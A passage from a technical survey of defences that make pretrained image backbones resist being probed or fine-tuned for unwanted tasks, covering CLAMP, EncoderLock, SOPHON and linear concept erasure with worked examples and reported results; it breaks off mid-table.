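Raising the condition number of a probe's loss surface slows training, but the user can largely make up for this by training longer. Suppose an alteration raises the condition number from 100 to 240, the same 2.4-fold increase that Zheng and colleagues achieved for the cars on ResNet-18. With the usual step size, 37% of the error in the shallowest direction remains after 100 steps on the original features, compared with 66% on the altered ones. After 1,000 steps, almost none remains on the original features and only 1.5% on the altered ones.

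Sarker and colleagues raise this objection against methods that change the loss surface around the starting point. They extend it to methods such as IMMA and task blocking, which simulate a few steps of the user's training and penalise the progress made in those steps. Real users run thousands of updates, and these methods do not limit progress after the last simulated step. They therefore do not provide what *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls strong resistance, which must hold however long the user trains.

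### A trap in the loss surface

*Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning*, listed on the NeurIPS 2025 website, proposes shaping the loss surface so that training on the unwanted task gets stuck in a minimum where the loss is still high. Its objective covers several steps of that training and limits the total fall in loss to the amount expected from the local geometry.

Local geometry means the slope and curvature around a point. If $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian at the start, and $d$ is the total movement of the weights, the standard second-order prediction of the fall is

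$$-g^\top d-\tfrac12\,d^\top H d .$$

Suppose the slope and curvature at the start of training predict that the loss will fall by 0.2, but simulated training lowers it by 1.5. The weights have reached a valley that the prediction missed. An objective built on this prediction would penalise the extra fall of 1.3.

The loss of a linear probe with squared error is exactly quadratic, so the predicted fall equals the actual fall whatever the features are, and there is never any excess to penalise. Predicting from the slope alone leaves no excess either, because a convex loss never falls by more than its initial slope predicts. Training also can't get stuck in a high minimum, because a convex loss has none. A trap of this kind makes sense only against a user who retrains part of the backbone, since the loss can then have several local minima.

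Rosati and colleagues doubt that traps are practical even for deep networks. They cite theoretical work suggesting that high minima are rare in such networks and computationally intractable to find. They also say that a user can escape one by adding random noise to each training step. These arguments concern networks in general, and a defender needs only one network with a working trap, but adding noise takes the user little compute.

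The trap paper reports that its method increases resistance to harmful training on several pretrained backbones and datasets while preserving accuracy on the original task. The method scores better on the paper's own measure, Relative Fine-Tuning Deviation, than methods that change only the curvature. The paper claims only competitive results on standard utility measures. These results don't show that the method suppresses a linear probe, and the convexity of the probe's loss is a reason to doubt that it does.

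### How shrinking steps limit the total distance

CLAMP, the method of Sarker and colleagues, limits the distance that the user's weights can travel. Let $T$ be the rule that turns the current weights into the next ones, so that $w_{t+1}=T(w_t)$. The rule is contractive in some region if it brings any two sets of weights there closer together by at least a fixed factor $c$, which is less than 1:

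$$\|T(w)-T(w')\|\le c\,\|w-w'\| .$$

Let $w$ and $w'$ be two successive sets of weights from the same training run. The distance between them is the length of one step, and the distance between $T(w)$ and $T(w')$ is the length of the next. Each step is therefore at most $c$ times as long as the one before.

If $c$ is 0.9 and the first step has length 1, the following steps have lengths of at most 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. Added together without end, they give at most

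$$1+0.9+0.81+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10 .$$

The weights can never move more than ten times the length of the first step. They can move 6.5 times that length in the first ten steps, but all the steps after the fiftieth together add at most 0.05 times that length.

The fixed factor is essential because steps can keep shrinking while their sum grows without limit. With steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum passes 7 within a thousand steps and 14 within a million.

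CLAMP applies this series only to the part of training that it doesn't simulate. It runs $N$ steps of the user's training and measures how far the loss falls. If the next step has length $\|u_N\|$, the remaining distance is at most

$$B=\frac{\|u_N\|}{1-c} .$$

The defender cares about the loss, so CLAMP converts this distance into a limit on the further fall:

$$\Delta L_{\text{tail}}\le \|g_N\|\,B+\frac{\beta}{2}B^2 .$$

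Here $g_N$ is the gradient after the simulated steps, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient can change within distance $B$. The predicted total gain over unlimited steps is the measured fall plus the limit on any gain after the simulated steps.

The limit can be loose. For example, a squared-error probe with curvatures between 0.2 and 1, trained with a step size of 0.5, has a contraction factor of 0.9. If the gradient has length 0.2, the next step has length 0.1 and $B$ is 1. The formula then limits the further fall in loss to 0.7, while the true maximum is 0.1. Convexity alone lowers the limit to 0.2, because it makes the second term unnecessary.

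### Enforcing contraction without a Hessian

An unsigned summary of the paper by Sarker and colleagues, on the website PaperNotes, describes CLAMP as two nested loops. The inner loop simulates the user's training on the unwanted task with an optimiser that the defender chooses. The outer loop then changes the released weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\lambda_{\text{primary}}L_{\text{primary}}+L_{\text{long}}+L_{\text{ctr}}+L_{\text{curv}}+L_{\text{inv}} .$$

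The first term is the ordinary loss on the original task. $L_{\text{long}}$ penalises the predicted total gain once it exceeds a small allowance. This prediction is valid only if the user's updates contract, which $L_{\text{ctr}}$ encourages.

For gradient descent, the exact contraction factor is the largest singular value of $I-\eta H$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Computing it from a full Hessian would be too expensive for a large model. CLAMP instead nudges the weights by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in a direction $v$, takes one training step from both positions, and measures how far apart the results are:

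$$\hat c\approx\frac{\|T(w_N+\varepsilon v)-T(w_N)\|}{\varepsilon} .$$

If the two positions start 0.001 apart and end 0.0009 apart, the estimate $\hat c$ is 0.9. A penalty pushes $\hat c$ below a chosen maximum, which is less than 1.

A few such nudges can miss the direction in which distances shrink most slowly. Suppose the updates halve distances in 511 of a probe's 512 feature directions but shrink them by only 0.1% in the last one. A random nudge would typically give a $\hat c$ of about 0.5, which would limit the remaining distance to twice the next step. The true factor is 0.999, which raises the limit to a thousand times the next step. This matters for suppression because a slow probe still has most to learn in the shallow directions.

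The penalty also cannot guarantee that the condition holds. The summary gives the penalty as the softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, of the difference between $\hat c$ and the chosen maximum. Unless the difference is rescaled, the function has almost the same slope just above the maximum as just below it, so training balances contraction against the other terms.

$L_{\text{curv}}$ penalises low curvature along the path of the simulated training. It estimates the curvature from three values of the loss, one at the current weights and one a small distance $\delta$ to either side. For the loss $3w^2$ at $w=1$, with $\delta=0.1$, the values are 2.43, 3 and 3.63, so the estimate is

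$$\frac{2.43-2\times3+3.63}{0.1^2}=6,$$

which is the exact second derivative. The idea is that sharp curvature prevents the user from taking large, effective steps. But a defender could satisfy this term simply by enlarging the features, which a user can offset with a smaller step size. The contraction penalty limits this somewhat, because plain gradient descent stops contracting once the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$.

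The last term, $L_{\text{inv}}$, raises the loss at the start of the unwanted task. Without it, training could reduce the predicted gain by making the released model better at that task from the start. The term has no effect on the backbone if the probe's weights all start at zero, because the probe then gives every class the same score. With 196 classes, the loss is then $\log 196$, or about 5.3, whatever the features are.

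*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* also avoids computing a Hessian, by estimating extreme curvatures from the gradients of small batches. It adds a term that creates a plateau, where a training step on harmful data hardly lowers the loss. The paper tests this method, BECON, on language models, not image probes.

### Protecting the original task

Only $L_{\text{primary}}$ directly rewards performance on the original task. For image classifiers, CLAMP changes the shared backbone instead of training a small add-on, so the terms that hinder the unwanted task can also damage the original one. The PaperNotes summary of Sarker and colleagues mentions two additional measures against this: a projection of harmful directions and a way of reducing conflicts between gradients.

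Methods of the second kind usually compare the gradients of the two goals. If they point in partly opposite directions, the method removes the conflicting part from one of them before updating the weights. For example, if the step for suppressing the cars is $(1,-1)$ and the step for preserving ImageNet is $(0,1)$, removing the conflict leaves $(1,0)$ for the cars. To a first approximation, this step no longer works against ImageNet, but it also suppresses the cars less. The objective does not protect a third task, such as telling flowers apart.

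### When the bound holds

The argument about shrinking steps holds only if every step uses the same update rule. Gradient descent on the whole dataset with a constant step size does this. Stochastic gradient descent does not, because each step uses a different batch of photographs and therefore a different rule. Its steps usually shrink at first, then level off at a size that depends on how much the batches differ. Adam's next step also depends on running averages of past gradients, so a bound for Adam would have to cover those averages as well as the current weights.

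A user can also change the learning rate during training. If the steps have shrunk to a tenth of their original length, raising the rate tenfold makes the next step as long as the first. In a deep network, the larger steps may move the weights out of the region where contraction holds.

That region must include everything within distance $B$ of the weights at the end of the simulation. If the updates contract throughout it, the weights stay inside and the bound is consistent. But CLAMP estimates $\hat c$ only near $w_N$. The PaperNotes summary of Sarker and colleagues lists this as a limitation and notes that the bound may fail for adaptive optimisers.

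Squared error avoids the problem of the region because its curvature is the same everywhere. With cross-entropy, the curvature falls as the probe becomes more confident. If the probe can classify all the training photographs correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights forever. No fixed factor below 1 then holds for the rest of training, and the distance the weights can move has no limit. Adding weight decay restores a finite optimum.

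Even a valid bound limits only the loss, not the accuracy. Suppose that, for every photograph, a partly trained probe gives the right car model a score of 0.02 and each of the other 195 models 0.01. If the target is 1 for the right model and 0 for the rest, the squared error is only 2% lower than at zero weights, yet the probe classifies every photograph correctly.

### What contraction means for a linear probe

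In the case that fits the theory best, contraction helps the user. A contractive rule that keeps the weights within its region leaves exactly one set of weights unchanged, and repeated steps always converge to it. Gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged only where the gradient is zero, which for a probe with a convex loss is the best probe. The geometric series therefore limits the distance to the best probe but does not stop the user from reaching it.

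With squared error and a step size of $1/\sigma_{\max}$, the contraction factor is

$$c=1-\frac1\kappa .$$

A condition number of 10 gives a factor of 0.9. The error then falls below 1% after 44 steps, and training is practically over. A condition number of 10,000 gives a factor of 0.9999, and the series then allows a total distance of 10,000 times the first step. The condition-number method therefore pushes $c$ towards 1, while CLAMP pushes it down. Newton's method reaches the optimum of this loss in a single step, so its factor is zero, which is the strongest possible contraction, yet the user would have finished training.

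CLAMP can still suppress a probe if the best one has little to gain. With half the squared error as the loss, $y$ as the labels for one class, and a probe that starts at zero, the greatest possible fall is

$$\tfrac12\,b^\top H^{-1}b,\qquad b=\tilde X^\top y,\quad H=\tilde X^\top\tilde X .$$

The greatest possible gain from training a probe measures how much of the labels' variation the features can explain. An invertible linear change to the features leaves this gain the same, because the best probe's scores don't change. A backbone can lower it only by discarding information that a linear layer could have used.

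A true limit on a linear probe's progress over unlimited training would mean removal. If the limit were 5% of the starting loss, no linear probe on those features could explain more than 5% of the labels' variation in the training data. CLAMP's limit does not guarantee this, because it depends on a local estimate of $c$ and on penalties that training may not satisfy.

### Results on cars and countries

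Sarker and colleagues compared CLAMP with the condition-number method on Stanford Cars and Country211. The scores below, from the PaperNotes summary of their paper, are similarity gap ratios, the percentage of the probe's original accuracy that the alteration removes.

| Unwanted task | Condition-number method | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, overall | 3.35 | 26.37 |
| Cars, after 10 passes | 7.91 | 29.38 |
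| Cars, after 50 passes | 1.58 | 24.46 |
| Country211, overall | 9.49 | 15.56 |

The condition-number method lost four fifths of its effect on Stanford Cars between the tenth and fiftieth passes through the training set, as the objection predicts, while CLAMP lost about a sixth. With batches of 128 photographs, 50 passes take 3,200 updates, so this test reaches the thousands of steps that motivated the method.

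The suppression is moderate. A score of 26 would lower a probe's accuracy from 28% to about 21%, and on Country211 the user would keep about 84% of the original accuracy. The lead over the older condition-number method also depends on how the experimenter trains the probe. Li and colleagues, who chose the best learning rate for each dataset, measured a score of 21 for that method on the same cars dataset, far above 3.35.

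On the benign task, where a lower score is better, CLAMP scored −2.01 in the Cars experiment and −0.36 in the Country211 experiment, so both altered networks were slightly more accurate than the original. These scores are relative changes. For example, −2.01 would correspond to a rise in accuracy from 70% to about 71.4%. The scores do not show how accurate either network was on ImageNet, or whether the same extra training without the suppression terms would have helped more.

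The lasting gap on the cars suggests that CLAMP removed some information, while the condition-number method may have removed hardly any. But a probe may not converge in 50 passes, and Li and colleagues found that CLAMP protects a ResNet-18 less at higher learning rates. If missing information were the only cause of the gap, reaching the same optimum faster should not change it. Computing the best squared-error probe directly for both networks would separate the effect of missing information from that of slow convergence.

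## Making the unwanted classes overlap in the features

A probe can tell two car models apart only if their photographs have different features. A defender can therefore suppress a task by training the backbone until photographs of different unwanted classes have similar features. This overlap lowers the best accuracy a probe can reach, whereas condition-number training mainly slows the probe's learning of the differences between classes.

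The amount of overlap depends on the distance between classes relative to the spread within each class. Suppose two equally common classes form normally distributed clouds of equal spread. If the centres are four standard deviations apart, the best probe classifies 97.7% of photographs correctly. At one standard deviation it gets 69% right, and at 0.2 it gets 54%. Dividing every feature by 100 shrinks the distance and the spread equally, so the overlap stays the same.

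Ding and colleagues designed EncoderLock to make the unwanted classes overlap even after a user trains a new classifier on the frozen features. Three earlier methods had related aims.

### Earlier methods

In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) aimed to prove ownership of a model and restrict it to authorised kinds of data. Their method, NTL, raises the loss on unauthorised data and pushes its features away from those of the authorised data. It assumes that the user keeps the model's own final layer. Pushing the features away does little against a new probe, because shifting all the unauthorised features by the same amount leaves their classes as far apart as before. Ding and colleagues retested NTL by training new classifiers on its frozen features. With MNIST-M (handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds) as the original task, accuracy on USPS (digits from scanned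 mail) fell only from 94.7% to 77.3%, and accuracy on the original task fell by 12.6 points. With the datasets swapped, accuracy on the unwanted task fell from 65.2% to 12.8%, so NTL works against probes only in some cases.

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tries to stop users from retraining a network for an unwanted task. The method alternates between countering up to 50 simulated steps of fine-tuning on the unwanted task and training normally on the original task. It mainly targets full fine-tuning, but the experiments include a linear probe. The original task was ImageNette, ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories, and the unwanted task was CIFAR-10, ten classes of small photographs. After 20 passes, the probe reached 44.5% on the unmodified network, 56.2% on an NTL network and 10.4% on the SOPHON network, where chance is 10%. SOPHON lowered ImageNette accuracy by 3.4 points.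 The probe on the unmodified network was still improving, so 20 passes may have been too few to show the highest accuracy it could reach. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the whole SOPHON network with Adam, accuracy was still 10% after ten passes but reached 50% after 20 and 76% after 50.

Zheng, Yang and Yeh considered a user with only a few pictures per class. Their method simulates the user's learning procedure, then changes the starting weights to lower the loss on permitted classes and raise it on restricted ones. Two of the simulated procedures normally freeze the backbone. They found these "extremely vulnerable", so they let them update the backbone too, to make the test harder. Their published results therefore do not measure suppression of a probe on a frozen backbone, which is probably easier to achieve. They scored each network by its drop ratio, which is the accuracy lost on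 restricted classes divided by the accuracy lost on permitted ones, measured when the permitted classes have lost about two points. In a test on ImageNet's mammals, giving the simplest learner 20 pictures per class instead of five reduced the ratio from 9.9 to 2.8.

### Choosing which weights to change

EncoderLock changes only a small share of the backbone's weights, to limit the damage to everything else. It computes the gradients of two losses on a batch from each task, $L_O$ for the original task and $L_U$ for the unwanted one, and gives each weight the score

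$$\left|\frac{\partial L_U/\partial \phi_i}{\partial L_O/\partial \phi_i}\right| ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the weight. If a small change in a weight affects the unwanted loss by 0.02 per unit and the original loss by 0.0001, the score is 200. A weight with gradients of 0.5 and 0.25 scores only 2, although it affects the unwanted task far more. In the supervised version, each round adds the 100 highest-scoring weights to the set that training may change, for up to 100 rounds. Ding and colleagues report that the supervised version changed less than 0.08% of the weights on average.

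The score is a rough guide to which weights are safe to change. In a well-trained network, the gradients of the original loss are close to zero for most weights, so small differences between batches can greatly change the ratio. A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. A weight at a sharp minimum of the original loss has a gradient of zero, but moving it far can still ruin the original task. The loss has to correct for such mistakes during training.

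### The loss and the simulated probe

The simplest objective would be $L_O-L_U$, but training could lower it without limit by making the unwanted loss enormous, whatever happened to the original task. EncoderLock instead minimises

$$L_O+\log\!\left(1+\alpha\,\frac{L_O}{L_U}\right),$$

with $\alpha=1000$ in the supervised version. The following invented values show how it balances the two tasks:

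| Original loss | Unwanted loss | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

Raising the unwanted loss to 2.3, the level of random guessing among ten classes, lowers the objective by 2.9. Most of that reduction disappears if the original loss also rises to 0.1. The objective also approaches zero whenever the original loss does, so it can be low without any suppression. For example, it is about 0.1 when the original loss is 0.00001 and the unwanted loss is 0.1.

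A high unwanted loss does not guarantee overlap either. If training swaps the features of two car models, an existing probe will confuse them every time, but a new probe will separate them as easily as before. EncoderLock therefore uses a loop that Ding and colleagues call self-challenging training. Each round has four steps:

1. Select more weights with the gradient score.
2. Change the selected weights to lower the objective, using the current simulated probe to compute the unwanted loss.
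3. Discard that probe and train a new one from random weights on the frozen features.
4. Measure the new probe's accuracy on separate pictures, and stop if it is below a chosen target or the limit on changed weights has been reached.

The encoder minimises the objective while the simulated probe maximises it. The probe can always give every class the same score, so with ten equally common classes its lowest possible loss is at most $\log 10$, or about 2.3. If a fully trained probe cannot do better than that, the features contain nothing about the classes that a probe of its kind can use. In practice, each round tests one probe with one training recipe, so the loop gives evidence of overlap but, unlike the methods that provably erase linear class information, does not guarantee it.

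### Working without labels or pictures

The supervised version needs labelled pictures of the unwanted task. An unsupervised version needs only the pictures and replaces both classification losses with a contrastive loss. This version makes altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping or blurring, and compares the features of all the copies in a batch. The loss is low when copies of the same picture have similar features and copies of different pictures do not. In a batch of four pictures, the loss is $\log 4$, or about 1.4, if all the features are identical, and close to zero if each picture's features resemble only those of its own copies.

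EncoderLock keeps this loss low for the original task's pictures and raises it for the unwanted ones, which makes the unwanted pictures hard to tell apart in general. This requires no simulated probe to retrain. However, because this version uses no labels, it cannot block one task while allowing another on the same pictures, a limit it shares with condition-number training. Deng and colleagues make the same point about two losses in SOPHON. They expect the loss that uses labels to block classification of faces by race while preserving classification by gender, and the loss without labels to block both. Their comparison of the two losses measures only the stability of training, so it does not test this prediction.

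A zero-shot version needs only a description of the unwanted task, such as "military vehicles". The language model GPT-4 writes ten prompts, and an image generator uses them to produce 1,000 pictures. Another network measures how similar the pictures from different prompts are, and GPT-4 rewrites prompts whose pictures are too similar. For example, "antique cannon" and "futuristic tank" gave similar pictures because both showed a barrel. The unsupervised version then trains on the generated pictures.

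### Results on digits

Ding and colleagues ran most of their tests on five datasets of the digits 0 to 9, with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels: MNIST, USPS, MNIST-M, SVHN (house numbers), and Synthetic Digits (computer-generated). Each dataset served as the original task, with each of the other four in turn as the unwanted task. The user trained a classifier on 10% of the unwanted task's training pictures. The table below gives the results for ResNet-18. Its last two columns show the average percentage of the unwanted tasks' accuracy that the alteration removed.

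| Original task | Original accuracy, supervised version (%) | Suppression, supervised | Suppression, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 → 99.1 | 72 | 73 |
| USPS | 96.1 → 95.7 | 77 | 62 |
| SVHN | 91.1 → 90.1 | 86 | 63 |
| MNIST-M | 91.5 → 90.4 | 81 | 67 |
| Synthetic Digits | 99.4 → 97.8 | 83 | 66 |

On VGG-11, an older convolutional network, the supervised version removed 64% to 79% and the unsupervised version 27% to 75%. Suppression was weakest when the original and unwanted tasks used similar datasets. With SVHN as the original task, the unsupervised version lowered accuracy on Synthetic Digits only from 97.0% to 94.0% on VGG-11, and from 95.1% to 88.9% on ResNet-18.

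Ding and colleagues also tried 16 classifiers on one altered VGG-11, with MNIST as the original task and USPS as the unwanted one. The classifiers had one to four layers, and the largest had 136 million weights. All of them scored over 99% on MNIST. The single-layer classifier, a linear probe, scored 99.12% on MNIST and 17.89% on USPS, where uniform random guessing gives 10%. None of the others scored higher on USPS.

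Twelve of the 16 classifiers scored exactly 17.89%, the share of zeros in USPS's standard test set (359 of 2,007 pictures). The other four scores match the shares of ones, twos and sixes. Each classifier therefore seems to have given every picture the same label, as would happen if the classes overlapped completely. But a fully trained classifier without useful features would choose zero, which is also the most common digit in the training set. The classifiers that chose two or six probably stopped training too early, so at least their low scores are not evidence that the features limit accuracy.

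In a separate test, Ding and colleagues raised the user's share of the unwanted training pictures from 10% to 100%. They report that accuracy stayed low for both the supervised and unsupervised versions, though the protection weakened slightly.

### Results on photographs

The tests on 224 by 224 pixel photographs are closer to realistic use. In one, the original task was classifying ImageNette images and the unwanted task was telling types of military vehicle apart.

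| Version | ImageNette, ResNet-18 (%) | Military vehicles, ResNet-18 (%) | Military vehicles, vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.6 | 60.6 | not stated |
| Supervised | 94.2 | 11.5 | 21.6 |
| Unsupervised | 93.4 | 18.3 | 18.2 |
| Zero-shot | 92.9 | 23.7 | 29.3 |

On ResNet-18, having less information about the unwanted task weakened suppression and increased the loss on the original task. The zero-shot result also depended heavily on the generated pictures. Accuracy on military vehicles fell only to 38.6% with GPT-4's first set of prompts and to 41.8% with prompts written by hand. Even with the refined prompts, it was 46.3% when the image generator ran for 5 steps instead of 50.

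The vision transformer was a public encoder from Facebook, pretrained on all of ImageNet without labels. The supervised version gave mixed results on four other unwanted tasks:

| Unwanted task | Unwanted accuracy (%) | ImageNette accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.0 → 36.7 | 87.3 → 86.8 |
| STL-10 | 73.5 → 10.5 | 87.3 → 86.8 |
| MNIST | 92.1 → 47.6 | 87.3 → 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.3 → 12.1 | 87.3 → 82.6 |

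STL-10 and CIFAR-10 share nine of their ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Yet probe accuracy fell to chance on STL-10 and stayed far above it on CIFAR-10, so the choice of images evidently matters as well as the choice of classes.

The images in these tests are the usual ImageNet size, but the original task has only ten very different classes, such as churches, golf balls and garbage trucks. Separating ten classes constrains a backbone far less than separating 1,000, so losses that are small on ImageNette may be larger on the full benchmark.

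### Damage to related classes

Making the unwanted classes overlap conflicts with the original task when both tasks need the same distinctions. A photograph of a convertible in Stanford Cars could also appear in ImageNet, where the network must tell it from a minivan. The defender can make all convertibles overlap with each other, and do the same for minivans, but must keep the two groups apart.

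This sets a lower limit on the probe's accuracy. Suppose the original task keeps $G$ groups of unwanted classes apart, and the $C$ unwanted classes are equally common. A probe that recognises the group and always names the same class from it is right in a share

$$\frac{G}{C}$$

of cases. If ImageNet distinguishes six body types among the 196 car models, the limit is about 3%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A defender could therefore suppress most of this task in principle without losing ImageNet's car categories. But if the unwanted task is just to tell convertibles from minivans, $G$ equals $C$, and any suppression has to damage ImageNet accuracy.

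One result by Ding and colleagues fits this limit. With MNIST as the original task, they tried to suppress EMNIST, which has 47 classes of handwritten characters. Ten of those classes are digits much like MNIST's, so the limit is 10/47, or 21%. Accuracy on EMNIST fell only to 32%. When they tried to suppress CIFAR-100, which contains photographs unlike MNIST's digits, accuracy fell to 1.2%, close to the 1% of random guessing.

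The USPS results are an apparent exception to this limit, since MNIST and USPS contain the same ten digits and only USPS accuracy collapsed. The altered network must be treating pictures from the two datasets differently, perhaps because of their framing or stroke thickness. Photographs of cars in ImageNet and Stanford Cars probably differ less in such ways, so success on digits is weak evidence that a defender could suppress recognition of car models as easily.

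Zheng, Yang and Yeh provide some evidence by category. They restricted one group of 38 ImageNet categories at a time and tested three few-shot learning methods on a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP. The table shows drop ratios; a higher ratio means more selective suppression.

| Restricted group | Ordinary fine-tuning | CoOp | Tip-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthropods | 15.9 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| Vehicles | 6.6 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
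| Coverings | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Clothing | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Average of nine groups | 7.7 | 4.6 | 5.9 |

Clothing had the lowest ratio of the nine groups with all three methods. It closely resembles some of the permitted categories, such as sandals, cloaks and cowboy boots, which are classed as coverings. Arthropods, which have few similar categories outside their group, had the highest ratio with two of the methods. Vehicles had below-average ratios with all three.

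These ratios, like overall ImageNet accuracy, can hide serious damage to a few categories. If 38 related categories among the 962 permitted ones each lost 20 points, the average over all 962 would fall by only 0.8 points.

Results on CIFAR-100 suggest that names are an unreliable guide to relatedness. The dataset has two groups of vehicles. With ordinary fine-tuning, restricting bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains gave a drop ratio of 2.6, the lowest of 19 groups. Restricting lawn mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors gave 14.2, above the average of 10.8.

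Zheng, Yang and Yeh used photographs of faces to measure the damage to each attribute separately. Suppressing blond hair also suppressed brown hair, and grey hair and baldness were similarly linked. When grey hair was the restricted attribute, the other attributes lost about twelve times as much as grey hair did.

Tasks that are neither original nor unwanted can suffer too. Ding and colleagues measured this on VGG-11 with SVHN as the original task and USPS as the unwanted one:

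| Dataset | Unmodified (%) | Supervised (%) | Unsupervised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (original) | 94.0 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| USPS (unwanted) | 92.7 | 19.7 | 17.1 |
| MNIST | 95.3 | 12.0 | 94.2 |
| MNIST-M | 71.5 | 51.9 | 70.3 |
| Synthetic Digits | 97.0 | 84.8 | 96.9 |

The supervised version harmed MNIST more than it harmed its target, while the unsupervised version left MNIST almost intact. But when USPS was the original task and MNIST-M the unwanted one, the unsupervised version did more harm to Synthetic Digits, lowering accuracy from 87.1% to 31.9%, compared with 60.9% for the supervised version.

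In the experiment on military vehicles, Ding and colleagues also trained probes for ordinary vehicles, weapons and animals. Performance fell most for weapons, and hardly more for ordinary vehicles than for animals. Heat maps of the image regions that most affected the prediction show that the unmodified network relied on a tank's gun barrel, while the network from the supervised version relied on its tracks. This may explain the result, because losing sensitivity to barrels would make firearms harder to tell apart but would matter little for sedans and buses.

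## Erasing class information from the features

EncoderLock tests individual probes, so it can show that those probes fail but not that every probe would. In linear concept erasure, the defender computes a matrix that gives all the unwanted classes the same average features. This provably prevents a linear probe trained with any of the usual losses from doing better than a constant guess, regardless of the optimiser or training time. Most of this research concerns text, often with the aim of removing a person's gender from a language model's features.

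### When a linear probe has nothing to learn

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) describe features as linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts the label more accurately than always naming the most common class. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, define the same idea through the loss. Features $X$ linearly guard the labels $Z$ if, for every loss $\ell$ that is convex in the probe's scores, the best linear probe is no better than the best constant answer:

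$$\inf_{W,b}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(WX+b,\,Z)\big]=\inf_{b}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(b,\,Z)\big].$$

Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex. Belrose and colleagues prove that features are linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean:

$$\mathbb E[X\mid Z=j]=\mathbb E[X]\quad\text{for every class } j.$$

Suppose first that all the classes have the same mean feature vector. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score for the class mean, so its average score is the same for every class. A constant probe could give that score to every photograph, and if the loss is convex, the constant probe's average loss would be no higher than the linear probe's. Now suppose the means differ. The cross-entropy loss then has a nonzero slope at the best constant probe, so a small step in a downhill direction lowers the loss.

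A third version of the condition is the easiest to compute. Let $Z_j$ be 1 for photographs of class $j$ and 0 for all others. The covariance between feature $i$ and this label is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,Z_j)=P(Z=j)\big(\mathbb E[X_i\mid Z=j]-\mathbb E[X_i]\big),$$

which is zero exactly when class $j$ has the overall mean for that feature. For the cars on ResNet-18, these covariances form a table $\Sigma_{XZ}$ with 512 rows and 196 columns, and erasure has to turn every entry into zero.

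Equal means do not guarantee that accuracy falls to chance. Suppose a feature takes the values −3, 1, 1 and 1 for one car model and 3, −1, −1 and −1 for another. Both means are zero, so a probe trained with squared error or cross-entropy ends with a weight of zero. But a user who assigns positive values to the first model and negative values to the second gets six of the eight photographs right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a pair of examples correctly.

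### The smallest change that works

Many matrices make the class means coincide, including one that sets all the features to zero. LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, is the one that changes the features least:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb E[X]).$$

Here $W$ is the whitening matrix $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$, and $W^{+}$ undoes it. $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. The formula subtracts the mean, whitens the features, picks out the part that correlates with the labels, returns that part to the original scale and subtracts it from $x$. It needs no gradient descent.

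"Least" refers to the average squared distance between the old and new features. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same matrix minimizes this distance whether all directions are weighted equally or some are weighted more heavily. This matrix usually changes the features less than an orthogonal projection, which deletes the directions in which the class means differ, because correlated features can partly replace what is deleted.

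A four-point example from the paper's appendix, recast here as photographs of two car models, shows the difference. The first feature depends only on the camera angle, which is 1 or −1. The second feature is the camera angle plus 1 for model A and the camera angle minus 1 for model B.

| Model | Original features | After LEACE | After one round of nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
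| B | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| A | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| B | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

On the original features, a probe that subtracts the first feature from the second identifies every photograph. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so

$$\Sigma_{XX}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{XZ}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

where a single label of 1 for A and −1 for B replaces the two columns. The formula reduces to multiplying the features by

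$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which replaces the second feature with a copy of the first. Each model now has one photograph at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while the camera angle survives intact. The average squared change is 1. An orthogonal projection would set the second feature to zero, for a change of 2.

The last column of the table shows the older method of Ravfogel and colleagues, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier for the unwanted label, deletes the directions the classifier uses, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. In the example, the first classifier has weights (−1, 1), and deleting that direction leaves every photograph on a diagonal line. The class means, (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), still differ, so the method needs a second round, which deletes the diagonal too and leaves no information about the camera angle.

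INLP removes more directions than necessary because a classifier's weights generally don't point along the difference between the class means. Belrose and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model, with 18 parts of speech as the classes. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 directions, and a classifier could still beat the majority rate, whereas LEACE removed 17 directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found a similar result for gender in word features. A single projection along the difference between the two means removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other features less.

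### How many directions an image task uses up

Because each photograph belongs to exactly one class, the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ add up to zero, so the columns for $C$ classes span at most $C-1$ directions. The counts below are calculated from the numbers of classes and features, not taken from published measurements.

| Unwanted task | Directions erased, at most | Left in ResNet-18 (of 512) | Left in a base-size ViT (of 768) |
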